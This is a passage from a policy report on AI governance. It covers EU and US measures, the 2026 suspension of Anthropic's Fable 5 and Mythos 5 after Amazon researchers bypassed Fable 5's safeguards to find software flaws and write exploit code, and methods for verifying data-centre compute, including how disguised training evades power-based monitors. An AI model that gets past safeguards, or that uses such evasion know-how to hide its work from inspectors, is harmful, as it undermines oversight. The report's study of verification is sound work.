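Data centre owners have also lost business. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting one of Nvidia's newer chips, the B300, fell by 7% in less than a month. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training home and use overseas chips mainly to run finished models. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts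 of power have reached China, where developers could use them for training.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to AI models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of its most powerful model, Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for trusted partners working on cybersecurity, with fewer safeguards. Three days later the department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

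Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)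 reported that every model the company had tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the attack code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and compute for government research.

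The legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department often uses such private letters to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security. But the regulation that the department cited in its letter to Anthropic concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and the order applied to foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found no precedent for such a worldwide requirement. A senior official later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that no review was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

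It is also unclear whether a company "exports" a model when it answers a foreigner's questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code, and BIS had earlier decided that potential access to a technology is not a release. The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which enough replies from a model can help a rival copy its abilities. The essay considers this a stretch, because the rules do not treat ordinary finished software as released source code just because an expert could laboriously reverse-engineer it. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court, but the government withdrew the order after 18 days.

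The episode still shows how quickly a host state can stop a private company's model without owning any of the company. Anthropic complied the same day, although it thought the order was wrong. But the government cited no written standard that Anthropic had broken, so other developers could not tell what would trigger another order. According to Nolan's article, officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

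Other countries had no say in the suspension, although it cut off their citizens. Anthropic says that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. The November chip rule also formally removed the Biden administration's unused export category for model weights. The United States therefore has less of a general framework for deciding when to restrict a model and relies more on individual letters.

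### Power over customers and power over supplies

The three measures depend on different things that a developer needs.

| | EU AI Act | US chip controls | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | European customers | Chips that are hard to replace | Authority over a company at home |
| What brings a developer under it | Selling a covered model in the EU | Needing a lot of compute and having ties to a listed country | A letter from the government |
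| What the developer can lose | Money or European sales | Compute for any purpose | Foreign users, and in practice all users |
| Safety standard | Yes | No | None in writing |
| Main gap | Models that nobody sells in the EU | Developers with enough chips of their own | Models from foreign developers |

A developer can escape EU rules by leaving the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new Llama models that could interpret images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. But a developer that wants to stay knows what it has to do, and the Commission can increase the pressure in steps.

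A developer that needs American chips has no such choice. But the chip rules apply regardless of how carefully a Chinese company tests its models. Moonshot could adopt the EU's whole code of practice and would still need a licence to rent more than the limit. The chip controls therefore put more pressure on developers than the EU's rules do, but only the EU's rules set out how to make a model safer.

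### Rules without agreement

Neither the EU AI Act nor the US chip controls count as coordination between states in the ordinary sense. The EU's 27 members agreed on the Act, but it also binds American and Chinese developers, whose governments had no vote. The chip controls are even less like a common rule, since their purpose is to keep a rival behind.

Defenders of the controls reply that other countries often join later. The United States acted largely alone when it restricted chip exports in 2022, but a year later CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, saw stronger alignment with important partners. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an incentive the United States offered, which was to exempt countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls. Their cooperation mattered because both countries make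 machines that chip factories need.

Partners do not always accept US controls, however. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into tiers. Industry and allied governments protested, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Even when supplier countries agree among themselves, they have no agreement with China, which has promised nothing in return for the chip controls and has strong reasons to evade them.

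After the United States tightened its chip controls in December 2024, China also retaliated, quickly restricting exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). A large EU fine for OpenAI or Anthropic could revive a dispute from August 2025, when President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies.

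Controls also encourage their targets to find substitutes. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although American rules were supposed to keep Chinese factories from making chips far below 14 nanometres. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that officials had underestimated how far a developer could get by combining large numbers of weaker chips, though this is very inefficient.

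The best defense of the chip controls is that China has been slow to replace American chips. Four years after the first controls, Chinese developers were still renting Nvidia chips abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. A delay of six months or a year can matter a great deal in AI. But supply controls probably weaken with use, because every tightening gives Chinese companies another reason to pay for domestic chips. Europe's power does not weaken in this way because it comes from access to European customers, for whom nobody can manufacture a substitute.

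### Models that stay inside the company

Neither the EU AI Act nor the US chip controls deal well with powerful models that developers keep for their own use. The AI Act applies to models on the market. Its preamble generally excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also excludes AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

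There are some ways around this. A developer must notify the Commission when a model it intends to sell crosses the compute threshold, which may be well before release. The Commission could also argue that an internal model is essential to a product if the company uses it to write code or prepare training data for the next model it sells. Nobody has tested that argument yet. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may show how willing the Commission is to examine work done before release.

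Chip controls affect internal models, since training them takes chips, but the United States does not ration chips to its own developers, who have the most capable internal systems. It could restrict those systems in other ways, and the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied inside Anthropic, barring its foreign staff from both models. Officials knew about these models because Anthropic had released them and Amazon's researchers had studied one of them. They would find it much harder to act against a model that only its developer knew about.

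## Checking how AI data centres are used

A limit on training compute would also cover models that developers do not release. The owner could keep the chips, the data and the finished model, but someone outside the company would have to check how much compute went into training. Nobody does this at present, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that rules that use compute thresholds rely on figures the developers report themselves.

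### The arithmetic of a training run

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the standard formula for training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, the chips do about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and four to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold.

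An inspector can approach the same number from the hardware:

capacity = chips × useful operations per second × time

An H100 spends part of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, is realistic. For a cluster of 16,000 such chips:

16,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (6.4 × 10^18) ≈ 15.6 million seconds, or about 180 days

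A site with 1,000 of these chips would need almost eight years to reach the limit, so an inspector can rule it out by counting its chips. The larger site could break the limit in six months, so its owner has to show what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting". Over 180 days, 16,000 chips provide about 69 million chip-hours. If the owner can prove that 60 million of them were used to answer customers' questions, the other 9 million are enough for only about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

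*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four tasks: confirming that the declared computing produced the declared models, testing whether those models meet the rules, checking that known data centres did no undeclared computing, and looking for hidden data centres. The table shows how developed the main methods are, based on readiness estimates by Ansari and by Scher and Thiergart, and on later experiments.

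| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and physical counts | How many chips a site has | Possible now, with access to factories and sites |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chips need better protection against tampering |
| Satellite and heat images | Large undeclared sites | In use |
| Power readings | Whether chips are training a model | Laboratory tests and simulations |
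| Network taps | What enters and leaves a site | Detailed designs |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work really ran | Works for models' answers, harder for training |
| Meters inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | Several years away |
| Inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers | Undeclared work and the purpose of declared work | Possible now |

### Finding the chips

New advanced AI chips are fairly easy to track because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at the factories could enter each chip in a register and follow it to a data centre.

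Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It was looking for large sites and used only public sources, so governments could do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

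A chip could also help prove where it is. A server in a known place sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the secret key the chip signs with can fake its location. For now, inspectors would do better to count the chips in person and install cameras.

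Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a group of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, including the rest of the servers and the cooling. At that rate, the 16,000-chip cluster would draw about 26 megawatts and be hard to hide.

The 16-chip group is far too small for satellites to find, but it uses as much electricity as about 20 American homes, so it would stand out on a residential meter. It would also be unusual among businesses because it runs day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only six with such a steady load. Electricity companies already search for hidden users this way. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at sites of about this size, so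 the utility compared the power leaving its substations with what customers' meters recorded. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

Chips that draw power through a large factory's meter would be much harder to spot, so inspectors would have to visit sites that might host them. Parshall calculates how many American sites they would need to visit for a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a hidden network. In many scenarios the number is close to the 30,000 or so workplace-safety inspections that the United States carries out each year, which is a lot of work but feasible for a large country.

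### Telling training from other work

An inspector standing beside a rack of chips can't see whether they are training a model or running a finished one to answer users (inference). But training and inference draw power differently. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The chip trained and ran 17 openly available language models and did 25 other things, including sitting idle.

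They used the recordings to build a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It first detects whether the chip is doing AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. Training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the weights, because memory speed limits this step and the chip briefly draws less power.

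Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which trains only a small add-on to the model and mixes this with real inference, only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule for that disguise, and a new disguise might need another. All four disguises slowed training, by 28–69%.

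An earlier experiment, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), used the chips' built-in sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar measurements once a second. Its classifier for detecting training was 98.2% accurate across nine types of chip, with false alarms on 3.06% of the work that wasn't training. It was only 43–87% accurate on the hardest cases of disguised training. The owner's software controls the sensor readings and could falsify them unless new hardware protects them. An outside probe avoids this problem, but inspectors would have to install and guard thousands of probes.

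Both classifiers learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded what the declared work looks like and treated everything else as suspicious. The test used one H200 GPU, one small model and 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

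One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if each of 16,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 1,800 an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating every alarm. The reference recordings are another weakness. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the "declared" work, the monitor can learn to accept training. Kimpson found that it may then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on honest work. Inspectors therefore need to control what runs during the recording.

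A single meter for a whole building would be much simpler to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The program needs only two readings a second. Within five minutes it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time.

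They also tried eight disguises. The only one that worked well was making extreme changes to the amount of work in each step. The strongest version escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the developer needed 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model with this disguise. That would lengthen the 180-day run to about 350 to 660 days on the same chips.

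These results are encouraging, but the power readings came from a simulation, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre with many chips. The meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other computing with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

### Checking the owner's declaration

Inspectors can also ask the owner to declare what the chips did and then test the declaration. A network tap helps by recording what passes through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the traffic. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the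 owner has to produce the original data for checking in a secure facility. If the owner has changed the data, the hash no longer matches.

The inspector doesn't need to check much of the traffic. If the owner has misreported a share *p* of the records, the chance that *k* random checks will include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. But an owner who falsifies a handful of records out of billions would probably not be caught, so the checks work best against cheating that involves a lot of data.

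Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's outside links would add less than 0.01% to its cost. Taps on the connections between chips would show more about the computing itself, but they would have to handle far more data. Outside taps make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though they don't stop anyone from training one.

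Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can still send text to customers but can't exchange data with the others fast enough to train a large model efficiently. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, but the owner could no longer switch the chips between inference and large training runs.

To check that a declared computation took place, an inspector can repeat part of it. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest training runs with different random starting points end with different weights, so comparing the results of a whole repeated run proves nothing. Short stretches are easier to check. The developer saves copies of the model during training and commits to them and to the order of the training data, for example by handing over hashes. The inspector then picks a stretch, starts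 from the saved copy and checks whether the same steps lead to nearly the same result. Repeating 1% of the 180-day run this way would occupy 160 chips for 180 days.

The result will not match exactly, only closely, because computers round their numbers. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different sum, and these differences can build up over a run. An inspector has to allow some difference to avoid accusing honest developers, but might miss cheating by allowing too much. *OVIG* (2026) sets the allowed difference by measuring how much honest results vary.

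Inspectors would also have to check declared inference, since an owner could claim that chips were serving customers when they were being used for training. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time. In the paper's own method, the inspector receives the random numbers that the provider used to choose each token. More than 98% of the tokens then match, and the inspector can tell within 300 tokens whether the provider has substituted a compressed version of the model.

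An inspector can repeat declared work to check that it happened, but this doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra computing a power meter could miss. With the meter alone, hidden work on Nvidia's A100 chip could, in the worst case, reach 116% of the chip's capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use numbers with fewer bits, which the chip processes faster. When the inspector could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

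This is a big improvement, but 5.9% of a large cluster is still a lot of computing. If the same share applied to 16,000 H100s running at full speed for 180 days, that would be about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The calculation assumes the best case for the cheater, so a real cheater would probably manage less.

### Chips that keep their own records

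A meter inside each chip could measure its use most directly, by counting its operations. Ansari notes that the H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the owner can get at them through the chip's own software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, such chips would become common some time between 2032 and the end of 2034.

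Adding a device to existing chips might be faster. In one design, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case, monitors what goes in and out, and can compare the chip's memory with the declared work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop and test one version in less than two years. If the processor can switch the chip off, it could also give an outside body the power to halt the work. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of this power.

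### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal things that no meter records, such as why a company started a training run or whether its managers told staff to hide one. Relying on people also requires no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research, and several have been used in other fields for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

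How well whistleblowing would work for AI depends on the country and the project. An engineer at an American company could report a secret training run to a newspaper, but someone in a military programme under an authoritarian government would risk prison or worse. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Interviews are also limited, because inspectors can't reliably tell when someone is lying, even with lie detectors.

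AI may also reduce the number of potential witnesses. A large training run now involves many engineers, any of whom might disclose it. If AI systems take over most of the research, a company could run a secret project with a handful of trusted people. Scher sees one advantage in this change, because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring employees.

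### Secrets and trusted equipment

Managed access can limit what human inspectors see, but the measuring equipment can still leak information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and even its weights. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second could therefore be used for spying as well as for safeguarding. A meter that takes two readings a second for a whole building reveals much less.

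Re-running work is even more sensitive, because someone has to load the real model and data into a computer. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides guard, where the inspector gets the result of a check but never sees the model. In theory, zero-knowledge proofs could make the guards unnecessary, because they show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. But Karvonen and colleagues report that one system took about 44 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a small model.

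The data centre's owner and the inspecting country may each distrust monitoring equipment supplied by the other. The owner may suspect a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors may suspect false readings. Examining the chips inside wouldn't fully reassure either side, since a capable government could hide a flaw that no known test would reliably find.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. A simple optical splitter copies the light in the cable that carries hashes to the inspector, so the owner can read everything the inspector receives and check that it contains only the hashes. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

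*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side bring computers it trusts, re-run the same work on them and compare results. Confidential data would never leave the site. If the results differed, both sides would know that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was cheating or a fault. They would need a long trial period to learn how often equipment fails when nobody is cheating.

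All of these designs also need guards, locks and cameras, since a tap on one cable is useless if the owner can lay another. Ansari argues that the equipment only has to make tampering visible, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This is a sensible standard, because no device can resist tampering by a government that has months of unsupervised access to it. But it only works if other states treat evidence of tampering as serious.

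### What a compute limit misses

More efficient training methods shrink the cluster that inspectors have to find. Parshall uses a current improvement rate of about threefold a year. After a year at that rate, a developer could match the results of the 16,000-chip run with about 5,300 of the same chips in the same 180 days. Those chips would draw less than 9 megawatts, which is below the level at which satellites are reliable. After two years, about 1,800 chips would be enough. An agreement that restricted research would probably slow this progress but not stop it.

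Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of the system to fail. Inspectors can watch known chips however small the limit is, and can keep tracking new ones from the factory. But smaller clusters fit into many more buildings and need fewer staff, so they leave fewer traces. An agreement that registers chips early, while dangerous models still need thousands of them, would therefore be easier to check than one that registers them later.

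Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on training. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and there is no known way to find every cluster of that size. Inspectors could detect the large experiments that some ideas need to show their value, but for other ideas they would have to rely on interviews, code reviews and whistleblowers.

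Inspectors can also learn little about how a model behaves from the amount of compute used to train it. Two models trained with the same number of operations may differ in whether they help someone make a weapon. If a rule concerns behaviour, inspectors have to test the model itself and make sure that the developer hasn't given them a different one. Hardware can help with the second task by confirming that the weights under test are the ones in use, but it can't improve the tests.

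### How much checking is enough

Better instruments would reduce these uncertainties, but governments would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Their instruments could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space from far away, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the site to tell which it was. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year. The United States had asked for eight to ten, and came down to seven.

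If instruments left 70 tremors a year unexplained and inspectors chose which to visit at random, seven visits would give them a 10% chance of catching a single secret test, and three visits about 4%. If the cheat carried out five tests in a year, the chance of catching at least one would rise to about 42% with seven visits and 20% with three. Seismologists could improve these odds by explaining more of the tremors. They could not say whether a 20% chance of exposure would deter a government, because that depended on what it hoped to gain from cheating and what would happen if it was caught.

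Soviet leaders regarded the visits as a cover for spying and wanted as few as possible. Many American senators thought even seven were too few and might have rejected a treaty on those terms. In August 1963 the three governments gave up on a complete ban and prohibited tests everywhere except underground, a limit each could check with its own instruments. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

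An AI agreement would involve similar judgements. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise escaped detection for a whole day in up to 13% of cases. A government might accept that risk if it thought one illegal training run would advance a rival by only a few months, but probably not if it thought the run could give the rival a decisive military advantage. States could also repeat the compromise of 1963 and limit only the large clusters that they can already detect. Developers could then keep improving their methods on smaller clusters, and each improvement would make the limit less effective.

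## Proposed international agreements that leave AI in national or private hands

Several full proposals for international AI agreements combine standards, checks and penalties, but they differ greatly in how much they would forbid. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes minimum safety standards backed by trade restrictions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries that regulate AI properly be allowed to import large numbers of the best chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes stopping developers from training more capable general models, possibly for decades. Under all three, the current owners would keep their laboratories and data centres.

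| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | An organisation whose board includes states with and without frontier AI, and outside experts | An agency that brings national rules into line | A council that starts with the United States and China |
| Who checks | National regulators check companies, and the organisation checks the regulators | National regulators, with monitoring and perhaps inspections by the agency | Inspectors at data centres, and each country's intelligence services |
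| Who punishes | Members, through trade restrictions | Countries that make chips, by withholding them | Members, through sanctions and, if those fail, disruption |
| What the developer still decides | What to build, and how to meet the standard | The same, though its largest training runs may need approval | How to run existing models, and what to do in small or specialised projects |

### Certifying countries

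Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulators enforce the agreed standards. Members would ban imports of goods that contain AI from an uncertified country or whose suppliers used it. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips to uncertified countries. The design borrows from civil aviation regulation and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

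Suppose Tarn, the invented developer, trains a larger model than it declared, and its government does nothing. The organisation withdraws the country's certificate, and members restrict trade with every AI company there, including those that followed the rules. Those companies have a strong reason to complain to their government, but they can't clear themselves individually because the organisation certifies only countries. The EU's airline blacklist did allow this, and Garuda left it before its Indonesian competitors.

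Some members might prefer to keep trading with the offender. In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. The restrictions would then apply unless governments agreed to spare the violator, whereas governments usually have to agree before they can punish one. A government could still quietly fail to enforce its law, but it would risk losing its certificate.

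The organisation would monitor companies directly only for governments that asked it to, mainly those without enough experts. Otherwise, it would learn about Tarn from a national regulator that might want to protect the company.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can see that a car comes from Mexico, but not that an engineer used an uncertified model to write its braking software. The plan leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules are more urgent and more feasible, because private companies do most frontier development, and that experience with them could help with military rules later. That order is reasonable, but until military rules exist, a government could avoid the civilian rules by moving a project to its defence ministry.

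### An agency that controls access to chips

In mid-2023 several academics, companies and political leaders, and the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, suggested an IAEA for AI. Belfield concedes that the idea had little substance at the time and tries to develop it.

Some critics said that governments did not agree on the danger. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply the evidence. Others said that software is intangible, and Belfield replies that training it needs physical hardware. The second reply is better, because governments that accept the same test results about what a model can do may still disagree about how much risk to take.

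Belfield's International AI Agency would develop standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. It would start small. National institutes would test models and agree on methods, and governments would set common risk thresholds at their AI summits. The agency would first check that companies had published what they promised, then try remote monitoring, and eventually audit the largest data centres. The IAEA also began with limited powers and had no model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s.

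Each government would ask its own developers for a risk assessment before a frontier training run. In time, developers might also need the regulator's approval for the run. Tarn would then still choose its research aims, but it would lose considerable operational control because it would have to persuade an official before starting its most important project.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the agency's standards. Its members would not sell large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to a country that failed to meet the standards until it complied again. The NPT similarly forbids its members to export nuclear material to countries that don't accept safeguards on it.

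Belfield thinks this would be easier to enforce than the nuclear rules. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A register of the best chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. New chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. The controlled chips are fewer than 1% of high-end chips, so the controls would hardly affect ordinary electronics.

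Unlike current American controls, the agreement would make access to chips depend on meeting a safety standard, so a country could gain access by regulating well.

In practice, China might not get that chance. Belfield expects the agency would probably begin as a group of American allies, because of general antagonism, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fears of spying. Other importers might also resent a few suppliers deciding who may have a powerful technology, an old complaint about the NPT. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and Belfield says it would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training made big clusters unnecessary.

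### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that no regulator could make it safe at present, because nobody knows how, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping.

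The draft agreement bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold California uses to regulate AI models and a tenth of the EU's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have prohibited training it. Companies could keep selling their existing models but could not train better general-purpose ones.

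Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, the largest unmonitored cluster would provide:

16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

The same cluster would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days. So the limit on chips protects well against a single hidden cluster trying to exceed the ban, but hardly at all against runs that merely lack approval.

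Scher and colleagues' draft would also forbid research that would make general AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect, but it would allow specialised work such as self-driving cars. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, then in three years a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that now takes 2.7 × 10^25. A single advance can also bring a large improvement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

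Inspectors would interview researchers and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Developers would still own their projects, but restricting them to approved methods would give the coalition much of the operational control.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. With so few members, the council could change thresholds quickly enough to keep up with the technology. Other countries could gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining the agreement, and might face sanctions if they refused. Most would have no vote at first on rules that limited their own research.

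If the coalition found someone working towards superintelligence, it would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions. Countries could then disrupt the project by other means. The restrictions would stay until several conditions were met, perhaps including years of success in alignment research and strong controls on misuse.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, expose some secrets, and create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. They argue that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom. They also admit that there is no political will for the plan, and suggest working up to it in stages, beginning with measures to build trust.

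A newer problem is that the draft mainly controls training and leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues warn that this would not be enough once AI could do much of the work of developing AI, because governments would then also have to control how people use finished models. AI may already be doing much of that work. METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

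### Plans to slow down

People inside the AI companies have mostly asked for something milder. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to slow AI development but doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. It later passed 1,300 signatures, according to the think tank IFP. The statement doesn't specify who would decide to slow down or how anyone would enforce the decision.

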